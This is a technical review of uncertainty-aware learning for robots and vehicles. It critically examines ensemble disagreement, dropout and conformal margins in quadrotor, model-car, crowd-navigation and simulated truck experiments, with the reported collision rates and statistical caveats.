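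*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares uncertainty-based braking with a uniform speed cut in simulated road driving. Its driving system brakes when the speeds proposed by its ensemble vary too much. On one benchmark, this rule modestly lowered vehicle collisions, from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre. In a separate test, driving 1 km/h slower everywhere raised the overall driving score about as much as the braking rule did, but the car ran out of time on more routes. The braking rule's advantage in that test came mainly from losing less time.

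Kahn and colleagues also tested whether the robots without an uncertainty term crashed at high speed only because the penalty for crashing was too small. With the uncertainty term switched off, they raised the collision weight, which multiplies the risk estimate, and found neither fewer crashes nor any significant change in final speed. A larger weight is no substitute for a measure of the networks' uncertainty, because when the estimated risk is almost zero, the product of weight and risk stays almost zero too. For the mistaken cylinder in the table, increasing the weight from 10 to 1,000 raises that product from 0.000003 to 0.0003, but it would have to reach 1 to halve the robot's speed under the squared task penalty.

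### The real quadrotor

The real flights used a Parrot Bebop 2, a small commercial quadrotor that sent camera images to a laptop and received velocity commands from it. The quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at a target speed of 1.6 m/s, more than three times the simulated speed, using 5 networks instead of 50.

Every training run started from the same six flights by a human pilot, four that passed the obstacle and two that hit it. Five rounds of autonomous flight followed, each with five flights from four starting positions. Kahn and colleagues completed five runs with the uncertainty weight set to 0 and five with it set to 2.

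The quadrotors with the uncertainty term had substantially fewer collisions, especially at higher speeds. They also took longer to approach the target speed and had not reached it by the end of training.

Some of the recorded collisions are pilot takeovers, which can make the collision counts less reliable. A pilot has good reason to take over earlier when a quadrotor is approaching an obstacle fast, and some of the flights the pilot stopped might have missed the obstacle. If this happened more often with fast quadrotors, the counts exaggerate the benefit of the uncertainty term. The simulated results do not have this problem, and they also show a benefit.

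Photographs of one training run with the uncertainty term show how the quadrotor's behaviour developed. In round 0, it misses the obstacle but flies slowly. In round 1, it flies faster and hits the obstacle. In round 2, it passes the obstacle at high speed.

The quadrotor crashed in the middle round. The planner picks a higher speed when the estimated risk falls, so the retrained networks had probably begun to predict less risk, or to agree more closely, before they could tell which flights would hit the obstacle. If the spread of their predictions had matched their ignorance exactly, the quadrotor would have stayed slow for longer. One run chosen as an illustration can't show how often this happened, and the photographs don't show the spread.

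Kahn and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor final speed. First, the method always takes the movement it currently rates best and never deliberately explores alternatives, so it can settle into slow flight and never collect the recordings that would justify flying faster. Second, the spread may have been too large.

These explanations call for different repairs. If the robot is slow out of habit, it needs to try faster flight, and the group suggests combining its method with exploration that is optimistic but still careful. If the spread is inflated, the robot needs a better estimator. Retraining the cautious robot's networks with recordings of fast flights from the runs without the uncertainty term could distinguish the two. If the spread then fell, missing experience was the cause; otherwise, the estimator would be the more likely cause, and the hand-set dropout rate would be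 an obvious thing to check.

The training may also have been too short. The real quadrotor trained for 5 rounds, compared with 20 for the simulated one, and higher weights slowed learning in simulation as well.

### The model car

The car was one-tenth scale and carried a webcam. It had to drive at 1.2 m/s in any direction while avoiding an obstacle and the side walls. It learned without human demonstrations, and the group let it collide at full speed, so its crash record does not depend on anyone's judgement.

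Each training run had ten rounds, with five drives from each of four starting positions in every round. A drive ended at the first collision or after five seconds. The group reports that the 200 drives in a run took about 15 minutes in total. They completed only two training runs with the uncertainty weight set to 0 and two with it set to 1.

The cars with the uncertainty term had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s and reached similar speeds. After training, almost 70 per cent of drives in each group were free of collisions, so the uncertainty term had no visible effect on the car's final skill.

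A difference of 13 per cent is small for so few runs. If 100 of the 400 drives without the uncertainty term ended in a crash above 0.6 m/s, and 87 of the 400 with it, chance alone would give the difference a standard deviation of about 12, nearly as large as the difference itself. That calculation assumes independent drives, but drives within one training run share the same networks, so the evidence is weaker than it suggests. The five-second limit also favours a cautious car, because a car travels only 3 metres in that time at 0.6 m/s, compared with 6 metres at 1.2 m/s.

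The car results are consistent with a real benefit, but they would not be surprising if the method had none. Most of the evidence for the method comes from the simulated quadrotor, which had the most repetitions and the only controls. The real quadrotor provides some further support.

Each of the three robots trained and was tested in the same place, with the same obstacle and the same set of starting positions. Everything was unfamiliar at first, but little was by the end of training, so the experiments show caution while data are scarce. Kahn and colleagues describe their method as cautious in unfamiliar environments, but the experiments do not show that a robot that has learned one room would slow down on entering another.

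One ability can be present without the other. With only a few recordings, the networks' predictions differ almost everywhere. After hundreds of drives in one room, the predictions agree for that room, but they may also agree for a different one. Testing for this requires a trained predictor and a changed environment, as in McAllister and colleagues' later work with recordings from a new building.

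### Later training runs on real cars

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments. Later groups have trained other vehicles with other formulas, and some repeated the central comparison between a robot that uses disagreement and one that does not.

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a tenth-scale car to drive fast around an outdoor figure-eight course. Levine also worked on the 2017 experiments. The car used an ensemble of networks instead of a separate collision predictor. Each network predicts a probability distribution over future reward, in which crashes and rollovers appear as a small chance of a very low reward.

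The car then scores an action by its conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. Disagreement lowers this average when some networks predict worse outcomes than the others. Suppose a successful drive is worth 100 and a crash 0. Four networks predict certain success, and a fifth predicts a 50 per cent chance of a crash. Their pooled predictions contain a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so the mean is 90, but the worst tenth consists entirely of crashes and averages 0. In one simulated rollover that Stachowicz and Levine examined, only one network in the ensemble had predicted the danger, so the mean stayed high while the average of the worst outcomes dropped.

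The car's maximum speed depends on uncertainty. It starts low and rises during training only while the worst outcomes predicted for faster driving remain acceptable. With plain bootstrapping, the networks can happen to agree about speeds that the car has never tried, so Stachowicz and Levine train each network to give widely spread predictions for actions beyond the current limit.

On the real course, the uncertainty-aware car failed twice during training, neither time above 2 m/s. A car trained with a standard method that maximizes average reward failed four times, twice above 2 m/s. The uncertainty-aware car also ended up faster, at 3.32 m/s compared with 2.92 m/s. Stachowicz and Levine say they cut failures by more than half, but their table shows exactly half, and they do not say how many times they repeated the training. If both methods were equally prone to failure, the uncertainty-aware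 car would still have two or fewer of the six failures about one time in three.

Their simulations are more informative, with five training runs for each version. Failures here are rollovers, not collisions.

| Version | Failures, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Failures, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| Full method | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
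| Without model uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| Without the moving speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Adding model uncertainty to an otherwise complete system cut failures by 43 per cent on flat ground and 39 per cent on bumpy ground. But without it, attention to bad outcomes and a gradually rising speed limit already achieved about three quarters of the total reduction relative to the standard method on both surfaces. A rising speed limit is therefore useful even when the networks' disagreement isn't used to set it. The 2017 experiments had no control that raised the limit on a timetable, and this result makes that omission seem more important.

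Caution did not make this car slower in the end, although it did slow the real quadrotor. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that frequent failures disrupt learning because a network must use part of its capacity to fit rare, extreme events. They also found that the car's performance fell sharply when it was too cautious, considering only the worst 5 per cent of outcomes or fewer.

Two experiments from ETH Zurich in 2026 used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits the kinetic energy lost in collisions, a measure much like the squared speed in the 2017 formula. Every network in an ensemble must predict that a driving strategy stays within the limit. For instance, if the limit is 3 and five networks predict losses of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, the strategy fails because the fifth prediction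 exceeds the limit, even though the mean is 2.6.

The car improved on its initial strategy and stayed within the limit throughout. A car that applied the limit only to the mean had higher costs during training. This is the closest another group has come to repeating Kahn and colleagues' main result on a physical vehicle, although it rests on three training runs per version. Unlike the Berkeley car, which started with nothing, the ETH car also started with recordings of real driving. Vignola and colleagues argue that safe learning is impossible without some prior knowledge, because no strategy can be certified before anything is known about the vehicle.

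In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use ensemble disagreement to decide when the car should return to a cautious strategy learned in a simulator. The car adds its cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of future cost, and switches to the cautious strategy if the total reaches a fixed budget. The forecast rises as the ensemble's predictions disagree more. For example, if the budget is 10, the cost so far is 3 and the forecast before adjusting for uncertainty is 4, the car continues when the adjustment adds 1, for a total of 8, and switches when it adds 5, for a total of 12.

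Over five training runs, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious strategy alone and met its safety constraint throughout. The constraint limits the expected total cost, so the car may still have touched a tyre. Wendl and colleagues also reward the car in its simulated practice for visiting uncertain situations, which partly avoids the quadrotor's problem of permanent slowness. The Berkeley group had recommended a similar cautious optimism nine years earlier.

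*ReBound* (2026) kept the speed limit fixed at 3.0 m/s while training a tenth-scale car on two real courses, with one training run on each. The car recovered from collisions by itself, whereas people had to carry the Berkeley vehicles back to the start after every attempt. A fixed limit needs no uncertainty estimate and caps the damage from any crash, but it allows a crash at full speed even on the first lap.

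In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026), an off-road vehicle adapted its speed to uncertainty in a learned model of its own motion. It covered about 3.3 kilometres of varied terrain at an average of 6.2 m/s. Its planner penalises hitting obstacles but not uncertainty itself, so the vehicle could drive fast even when its future position was uncertain, and slow down to pass between a tree and a ditch, where the same uncertainty could mean a collision. This case study shows how the vehicle chose its speed, but it does not compare crash rates during learning.

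## Simulated pedestrians and altered sensor readings

The experiments of Kahn and colleagues did not show whether disagreement rises when conditions change after training. Lütjens and colleagues (2019) tested this in simulation with a moving obstacle. They trained a robot under one set of conditions, changed those conditions, and measured disagreement and collisions.

Their collision predictor is an ensemble of five recurrent networks, which carry information from each step of a sequence to the next. Each network has one layer of 16 units. It receives the obstacle's recent positions and velocities, its radius, the robot's own recent actions and the position of the goal, and it predicts the probability of a collision for each of 11 headings. Training took 20 minutes on a small cloud computer.

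The only obstacle always cooperated during training. It followed the reciprocal velocity obstacles rule, under which two agents on a collision course each make half of the adjustment needed to avoid it, on the assumption that the other will make the rest.

### Obstacles on the untrained side

Lütjens and colleagues first ran a smaller test with only two inputs, the robot's heading and the direction to the obstacle. The robot chose its headings at random, and every obstacle in the training data was on its right. For obstacles on that side, the trained networks predicted collisions accurately and with little disagreement.

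The group then placed obstacles on the left. For headings towards them, the networks predicted a mixture of collisions and safe passages, so the predictions themselves were useless. But disagreement between the networks was high for these headings and lower for headings away from the obstacles. A planner could therefore choose a heading that the networks predicted to be safe with little disagreement.

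The networks had probably learned that headings far from an obstacle are safe, and this carried over to the other side. The pattern is simple with two inputs, so the test shows that disagreement among the networks can indicate an unfamiliar obstacle, but not how often it will with richer observations.

### Four altered readings

In the full simulation, Lütjens and colleagues altered the robot's readings of the obstacle in four ways, none of which occurred in training. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres to the position and 0.5 m/s to the velocity, dropped each reading with 20 per cent probability, hid the velocity, or hid the position. At each time step they summed the variances of the predicted collision probabilities across all 11 headings, then averaged these sums over 20 sessions of 50 episodes.

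Dividing the sums by 11 gives the average variance per heading, which cannot exceed 0.25. The last column compares the robot's collisions with those of a baseline robot trained with an uncertainty weight of zero. The group published the collision results as a chart and stated only the direction of each difference in the text.

| Readings | Summed variance | Variance per heading | Share of maximum | Collisions against baseline |
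|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 0.033 | 13% | Similar |
| Noise added | 0.820 | 0.075 | 30% | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 0.125 | 50% | Fewer |
| 20% dropped | 1.93 | 0.175 | 70% | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 0.219 | 88% | Fewer |

With the position hidden, the predictions were close to evenly split. If every prediction were exactly 0 or 1, about a third of them would have to differ from the rest to produce the variance of 0.219, and less extreme predictions would have to be split even more evenly. With normal readings, one differing prediction in 30 would be enough to produce the variance found.

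The same figure implies that the individual predictions were, on average, nearly certain. For any set of probabilities p with mean μ, the variance equals μ(1 − μ) minus the average of p(1 − p). Since μ(1 − μ) is at most 0.25, the average of p(1 − p) with the position hidden was at most 0.031, the value for a prediction of 3 or 97 per cent. Sensible networks that did not know where the obstacle was would all predict roughly the usual collision rate for each heading. These networks instead made nearly certain predictions that contradicted one another. A single network would have been badly overconfident here, as the disagreement within the ensemble revealed.

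The gaps between the averages are large compared with the reported standard deviations (0.03 to 0.13). But a robot has to judge a single moment, and averages over thousands of time steps do not show how often a noisy reading produces no more disagreement than a normal one.

The uncertainty term did not always help more when disagreement was higher. Dropped readings produced the second-highest variance, and the baseline robot took longer to reach its goal, but the uncertainty term did not reduce collisions. One possible reason is that the gaps in the readings were short. With a drop rate of 20 per cent, three readings in a row go missing less than 1 per cent of the time, so the baseline robot could usually correct its course at the next step, which may have left few extra collisions to prevent.

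The baseline and the uncertainty-aware robot also learned from different recordings, in addition to differing in their final caution. The baseline's uncertainty weight was zero throughout training, whereas the other robot spent most of its training seeking out disagreement. The recordings this produced could have improved its predictions under altered conditions, even without the penalty. Testing the uncertainty-aware robot's trained networks with the weight set to zero would separate the effect of the recordings from that of the penalty.

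### Seeking disagreement before avoiding it

Lütjens and colleagues raise the uncertainty weight from negative to positive during training to keep early caution from suppressing exploration. They also do this because averaging 100 predictions removes much of the random variation that would otherwise make the robot try something new.

They tested the schedule on a separate task, in which a fixed obstacle stood between the robot and its goal. Before training, the collision predictions carry no information, so the robot chooses its actions by time to goal and drives straight at the obstacle. When the obstacle was far from the starting point, robots learned to avoid nearly all collisions whether the weight was constant or rising.

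When it was close, the robot with a constant weight got stuck in a local minimum, and 80 per cent of its runs ended in a collision. In a local minimum, small changes in behaviour bring no improvement, although a very different route would. A constant penalty can keep the robot there. The robot has never driven the detour, so the networks' predictions for it are likely to differ, and the penalty counts this difference against the detour. A negative weight rewards the difference and so encourages the robot to try the detour. The robot with the rising weight ended up with fewer collisions.

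Lütjens and colleagues did not compare the schedule with a simpler way of exploring, such as an occasional random heading. Their result therefore shows that the robot needed to explore, but not that disagreement was a particularly good way to guide exploration.

### Pedestrians who do not give way

The paper opens with a picture of an uncooperative pedestrian on a personal vehicle, whom the robot is supposed to recognise as unfamiliar and avoid. But when the group tested a robot trained with cooperative obstacles on uncooperative ones, the disagreement did not rise significantly. They report this in the discussion section and give no numbers.

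The four earlier alterations corrupted or removed sensor readings that the networks received. In this test the readings are accurate, and only the obstacle's behaviour has changed. This is more worrying because a robot can often check for missing readings or implausible noise without a neural network.

Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations. Uncooperative obstacles may not be new to the networks, since cooperative obstacles also move in a straight line while far from the robot, so the networks may have generalised to both kinds. Alternatively, dropout may have been overconfident, as other researchers had already found.

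Under the first explanation, familiar readings can lead to a correct prediction, or to a wrong one if the same readings now have different consequences. Suppose the robot and a pedestrian need 0.6 metres of sideways separation to pass, and each normally provides half. A robot that moves 0.3 metres aside will hit a pedestrian who keeps going straight. All five networks learned from pedestrians who moved aside, so they can all agree that 0.3 metres is enough.

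Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing the trained robot against cooperative and uncooperative obstacles from the same starting positions, then comparing the predicted collision probabilities with the observed collision rates. If the probabilities matched the rates for uncooperative obstacles, the networks would have generalised, and their low disagreement would be justified.

If collisions were more frequent than predicted, the researchers would need to run other estimators on the same recordings, such as a larger ensemble without dropout. A clear rise in disagreement among that ensemble's members would point to dropout as the cause. If no estimator's uncertainty rose, the readings would be similar to those in training and only their consequences would be new, so the remedy would be to train with uncooperative obstacles. The moments just before the closest approach would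 be the most informative, because a cooperative obstacle would already have swerved by then.

*Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) tested a small physical robot that had trained with simulated pedestrians who never stopped moving. The robot identified people who stood still or stopped as unpredictable, and kept further away from them than a robot with the standard policy did. The two robots behaved alike in familiar encounters.

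The training pedestrians never stood still, so a velocity of zero is an unusual reading. The readings from a pedestrian who walks straight on without yielding look normal until very late. The experiment did not include erratic movements such as zigzagging because the robot's image processing was too slow and its camera's field of view too narrow.

Researchers can also test a simulated robot against pedestrians who do not yield by using recordings of real people, who cannot react to the robot. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) describes such a test with people filmed in a corridor three metres wide. With one person walking towards it, the simulated robot kept at least 0.89 metres away. The paper demonstrates the planner in two situations, one with a single pedestrian and one with several, which is too few to estimate a collision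 rate.

### Disagreement about what to do

*Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues, 2024) compares dropout with ensembles for a simulated robot among pedestrians. A single network, called a policy, turns each observation directly into a mean and a variance for the robot's speed and change of heading. The robot doesn't use a collision predictor to choose its movements.

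The group obtains 20 such outputs, either from one network with dropout or from 20 separately trained networks. The variance of the 20 means estimates model uncertainty, and the average of the 20 variances estimates irreducible uncertainty. These numbers measure disagreement about the action, which is only indirectly related to danger. The disagreement is large when half the networks steer left of a pedestrian and half steer right, although both routes may be safe, and it is zero when all of them steer straight at her.

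Flögel and colleagues trained the policies with one pedestrian who swapped places with the robot, then added noise to the observations or actions, made the pedestrian up to eight times as fast, or added more people. At eight times the normal speed, the dropout estimate of model uncertainty about the heading was 2.75 times its usual value, while the ensemble's estimate hardly changed. As in the test with uncooperative obstacles, an estimator failed to respond to a change in how people moved, but dropout cannot explain the failure this time, because the ensemble did not use it to estimate uncertainty.

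Dropout's better result is unexpected because the method has a reputation for underestimating uncertainty. Flögel and colleagues switched off 10 per cent of the units during training and 50 per cent during testing, and found the testing rate crucial. A designer who does not know which changes to expect has no obvious way to choose that rate.

The robot switches to a cautious collision-avoidance rule when the uncertainty is high, a person is close, and the robot and the person are not already moving apart. The rule treats people as one and a half times their real size. The group ruled out slowing down for the same reason as Lütjens and colleagues did. The table shows the percentage of collisions that the switch prevented.

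| Change | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 100% | 79% |
| Noisy actions | 6% | 0% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |

Both methods probably fail under noisy actions because the noise also distorts the cautious rule's commands. The other percentages are relative to a robot that never switches. A robot that switched whenever a person came close, whatever its uncertainty, might also have prevented many of these collisions, but Flögel and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also set the thresholds by hand after analysing how uncertainty responded to the same kinds of change, which favours both methods.

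Training with dropout somewhat reduced collisions in unfamiliar layouts even without the switch, when nothing monitored the uncertainty. In a separate test, a policy trained with dropout in one staged type of encounter collided in 0.1 per cent of episodes of that type, and in 2.5 and 4.5 per cent of episodes in two other layouts. The rates for a standard policy trained in the same type of encounter were 0.2, 4.4 and 4.7 per cent.

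### Discarding disputed waypoints

*Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (Sun, Diao and colleagues, 2025) uses ensemble disagreement to decide which risk estimates the planner may use. The robot considers many possible waypoints, which are nearby points it could drive to next. Three networks each estimate the risk of every waypoint, giving a mean and a variance.

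The networks learned from 39,653 examples that the group labelled with a hand-written formula. The formula gives a higher risk to waypoints whose path comes close to an obstacle, meets people head-on or leads away from the goal. This risk is a score rather than a collision probability.

The robot first discards waypoints on which the networks disagree too much. It then discards those for which any network predicts too high a risk in the worst cases, and drives towards the remaining waypoint with the lowest estimated risk. A model-predictive controller carries out the movement and enforces a minimum distance from obstacles.

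The disagreement measure accounts for each network's predicted variance. When the three networks predict equal variances, the measure is 0 if their means agree and approaches log 3, or 1.10, as the means move far apart. Suppose two networks predict a mean risk of 2 and the third predicts 6. If all three predict a variance of 1, the measure is 0.57. If they predict a variance of 16, it is only 0.10, because the difference of 4 is then just one standard deviation of the predicted noise.

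Sun and colleagues ran 100 simulated trips in each of four settings, with 5 to 30 people. They compared the ensemble with a controller that used the hand-written formula directly. The table shows how often each robot reached its goal.

| People | Fixed obstacle | Formula alone | Ensemble and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| React to the robot | No | 93% | 98% |
| React to the robot | Yes | 89% | 93% |
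| Ignore the robot | No | 74% | 81% |
| Ignore the robot | Yes | 71% | 80% |

Failures include trips longer than 200 seconds, so these figures are not collision rates. Each difference between the controllers is smaller than two standard errors, but all four favour the ensemble, and together they are unlikely to be due to chance. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from disagreement, because no controller in the comparison used the ensemble without its filters.

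Pedestrians who ignored the robot lowered the ensemble's success rate by 17 percentage points without the obstacle and 13 with it. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the drop, because such pedestrians are harder to avoid even when the robot has trained with them. Still, filtering out estimates on which the ensemble's members disagreed left much of the problem with uncooperative pedestrians unsolved.

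### Margins from recent prediction errors

Conformal prediction estimates uncertainty from past prediction errors instead of disagreement between networks. The robot predicts where a person will be, measures how far off the prediction was, and uses such errors to decide how much space to leave around the next prediction. An error counts even if every network would have made the same one. The method can therefore react to a pedestrian who fails to give way, provided the robot has time to observe this behavior.

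Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, use an adaptive version that updates the margin for each pedestrian at every time step:

new margin = old margin + γ·(miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error was larger than the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the miss rate the designer will accept, and γ sets how fast the margin adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 metres, each miss widens the margin by 9 centimetres and each success narrows it by 1 centimetre. The margin stops drifting when there are nine successes for every miss.

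Adding up the updates over T steps shows what this guarantees:

share of misses = α + (final margin − initial margin)/(γT)

If the margin always stays between 0 and 1 metre, the share of misses over 200 steps cannot exceed 0.15 with these values. Over 40 steps it can reach 0.35. This limit holds however people behave, but it applies only to the average over time, so all the misses may fall in the few seconds when someone is crossing the robot's path. A margin that starts at 10 centimetres needs ten misses in a row to reach a metre. Adjusting the margin faster would help in those seconds but would make it fluctuate in ordinary conditions, so Yao and colleagues run several adjustment speeds in parallel and favour those that have recently worked best.

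The policy receives the margins and the predicted positions. During training, it must also keep its intrusions into the circles around those positions near a fixed limit. Yao and colleagues limit intrusions instead of collisions because collisions are too rare to provide much guidance.

In crowds like those used for training, the full system collided in 2.9 per cent of episodes. A policy without margins collided in 7.3 per cent, and a policy with margins but no limit on intrusions collided in 5.9 per cent, so most of the improvement came with the limit. The full system also took longer, 17.5 seconds on average, against 12.9 for the policy without margins, so some of its safety may come from taking wider detours in general. A predictor that assumed constant walking speed and direction did nearly as well as a learned one, with collisions in 3.7 per cent of episodes.

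Yao and colleagues report that their robot also performed better than others when simulated pedestrians rushed, followed a different behaviour model or walked in groups. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) later tested the same system under harder changes and proposed two modifications.

The first modification replaces the circles with ellipses. Errors are often larger in one direction, for example along a person's path when she speeds up. A circle that covers an error of 1 metre has an area of 3.1 square metres, while an ellipse that reaches 1 metre along the path and 0.3 metres to each side has an area of 0.9 square metres. The robot learns the shape from the directions of earlier errors and adjusts the size with the conformal rule. The second modification bases the training penalty for unsafe behaviour on the worst 5 per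 cent of episodes instead of the average.

The table gives collision rates. CrowdNav++ is an earlier learned controller that uses predicted trajectories without conformal margins.

| System | As in training | Crossing crowd | Merging crowd | People speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 12.4% | 39.4% | 35.1% | 45.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | 2.7% | 26.8% | 19.9% | 30.1% |
| Li and colleagues, circles | Not given | 25.5% | 15.2% | 25.1% |
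| Li and colleagues, ellipses | 2.2% | 21.4% | 13.3% | 24.3% |

Despite the margins, the collision rate for Yao and colleagues' system was 7 to 11 times as high in the altered crowds as in the familiar one. Its lead over CrowdNav++, already 9.7 percentage points in the familiar crowd, grew by only 3 to 6 points in the altered ones. The ellipses account for most of the further gain in the crossing crowd, and the new training penalty accounts for most of it in the other two.

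Li and colleagues also measured how often people were inside the predicted regions, which should have been 90 per cent of the time. In the crossing crowd, the circles for one step ahead contained 88 per cent of positions after 10 steps, 52 per cent after 40 and 91 per cent after 80. Their average area grew from 0.1 to 1.1 and then 2.1 square metres, so the margins adapted, but they were far too small in the middle of the encounter. The ellipses contained 74 per cent of positions after 40 steps, with about half the area of the circles. Both systems cap the margin at 1 metre, which removes the guarantee whenever a larger margin is needed.

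The robot's limited speed, as well as its unfamiliarity with the crossing crowd, may have contributed to the extra collisions. People in that crowd walked at about 1.8 m/s, while the robot could move at no more than 1 m/s, so it might not have been able to get out of the way even with a perfect forecast. Training a robot on the crossing crowd would show how many of these collisions were avoidable.

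Robots can gain time by sharing what they see. In *CoopUQ* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), three simulated robots combine their laser-scanner data to forecast which parts of the floor will soon be occupied, including areas that one of them cannot see. The system draws several forecasts from one trained model, and the policy is penalised for moving near places where the forecasts are too uncertain. In familiar conditions, 3 per cent of trips ended in a collision with a person, compared with 10 per cent without sharing and 13 per cent when sharing, uncertainty estimates and the penalty were all removed.

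Success rates fell from 90 per cent to about 80 per cent in denser crowds and about 84 per cent when people rushed. Wang and colleagues do not give the collision rates for these tests in their text. All the forecasts come from the same model, so their spread mainly reflects the variety of movements in its training data. The spread can therefore stay small when a person moves in a way that the data does not include.

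## Simulated road traffic outside the training conditions

Hoel and colleagues tested ensembles on trucks in simulated traffic, where a late reaction is harder to correct than at walking pace. Their networks predict the long-run value of each action rather than the probability of a collision. A likely collision lowers that value.

Estimating values lets the truck react earlier than predicting collisions over a short horizon. At 25 m/s, a collision predictor with a two-second horizon covers only 50 metres, but the truck needs 78 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². A value has no fixed horizon. On the highway, a reward one minute away still counts for more than half as much as an immediate one, so the networks can assign an action a lower value long before the truck has to brake.

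The drawback is that the networks can disagree about things other than collisions. Suppose an action on the highway is worth about 90 points. A collision subtracts 10 points and ends the drive, so the truck also loses the 90, and each percentage point of collision probability lowers the value by about 1 point. The highway threshold, 0.02 times the mean, allows a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points. The networks reach that limit if their collision probabilities have a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

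They can also reach it when their predictions of a delay differ. If the reward is proportional to speed, driving at 15 m/s instead of 25 m/s reduces the reward by 0.4 points per second. If predictions of how long a slow car will hold up the truck have a standard deviation of 4.5 seconds, the effect is the same. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the truck faces a danger or a delay.

### Unfamiliar vehicles on a one-way highway

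In the highway study, Hoel and colleagues trained an agent to drive a 16-metre truck and trailer on a three-lane, one-way road with 25 cars, whose preferred speeds ranged from 15 to 35 m/s. The agent received the exact position and speed of every vehicle within 200 metres. Once per second it chose one of ten actions: hard braking and nine combinations of a lane choice with gentle acceleration, gentle braking or a steady speed.

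The fixed random part in each of the ten networks is called a randomized prior function and comes from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each network also stored only about half of the truck's experiences, chosen at random. At the start of every training drive, the truck picked one network and used it for the whole drive, so it tried different behaviour from one drive to the next.

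The group based the threshold of 0.02 on test drives in ordinary traffic, running 100 after every 50,000 training steps. After about four million steps, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean settled near 0.01 and varied little. They then tested the truck, after five million training steps, in situations that were not in its training. They compared it with a truck that used a single network, trained with a standard method called a deep Q-network.

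In various encounters with oncoming vehicles, the ratio exceeded 0.2, ten times the threshold. Hoel and colleagues do not report the outcomes of these encounters. The fallback action keeps the truck in its lane and brakes, which would do little to prevent a head-on collision if the other vehicle were in the same lane.

In the second case, a vehicle had stopped 300 metres ahead, and slower traffic in the centre lane left no room to change lanes. The single-network truck braked too late and crashed. The ensemble truck would also have crashed if it had chosen the action with the highest mean value, which was to keep its speed. But as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, the ratio for every action exceeded the threshold, and the truck braked hard and stopped in time. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² would have needed 312 metres. Hard braking had to begin within about 122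 metres, or just under five seconds, of detecting the vehicle.

In the third case, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s while a slow vehicle blocked the truck's lane. The truck controlled by a single network changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also assigned the highest mean values to changing lanes, but the ratio for those actions was just over 0.025, so the rule excluded them. The ensemble's truck instead stayed in its lane and braked gently, an action with a ratio of about 0.015, then changed lanes once the car had passed.

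This response was possible because the method judged each action separately. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead combines the disagreement over all actions into one number for the whole situation. That number can be used to detect an unfamiliar situation, but not to determine that there is less disagreement over braking gently than over pulling out.

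The margin in the third case is narrow. A threshold of 0.03 would have allowed the lane change, and one of 0.01 would have excluded gentle braking too. The ratio also depends on chance, because it comes from only ten networks. If their values were independent draws from a normal distribution, their standard deviation would have a sampling error of about 24 per cent, and an ensemble with a true ratio of 0.025 would come out below 0.02 about one time in four. The truck can't abort a lane change, so a single second below the threshold could cause the crash.

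All three cases were also easy to recognise, since a simple check for wrong-way driving or speeds outside 15 to 35 m/s would have flagged them without a neural network. The ensemble would be more useful if it also reacted to drivers who behave unusually at normal speeds, such as by repeatedly cutting in and braking. The study shows that the rule can prevent crashes that the mean values would have caused, but it staged too few encounters to establish how often this would happen.

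### Faster cross traffic

Hoel and colleagues then applied the method to intersections and varied the speed of the other cars. Their vehicle approached at 10 m/s and had to cross the paths of up to four cars, whose preferred speeds in training were between 8 and 12 m/s. A quarter of these cars stopped at the intersection, while the rest drove through regardless of what the vehicle did.

The uncertainty rule eliminated the occasional collisions that the trained ensemble had in its 100 ordinary test drives. In one of these collisions, the vehicle braked too late, and the ratio rose sharply while it was choosing the wrong actions. Hoel and colleagues think such situations were rare in training, giving the learning parts of the networks few chances to cancel the random parts. A high ratio can therefore identify gaps within the range of training conditions as well as outside it.

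Zero collisions in 100 drives is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. The group had also chosen the threshold after looking at ratios from ordinary test drives of this kind, so the result is not a fully independent check.

To test the vehicle outside its training conditions, Hoel and colleagues gave all the other cars the same speed and raised it in steps from 10 to 20 m/s. The rule prevented most of the additional collisions, and the vehicle used the fallback action in more drives as the speed increased. They published the collision rates as a chart without counts and do not say which collisions remained or why.

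The failed drives have at least two plausible causes. The networks may have wrongly agreed that the vehicle could cross in time, or they may have begun to disagree only when it was too late to stop. Comparing the ratio with the remaining stopping distance in each failed drive would distinguish these causes. A lower threshold or earlier braking could help if the warning came too late, but neither would help much if the networks firmly agreed on a wrong value.

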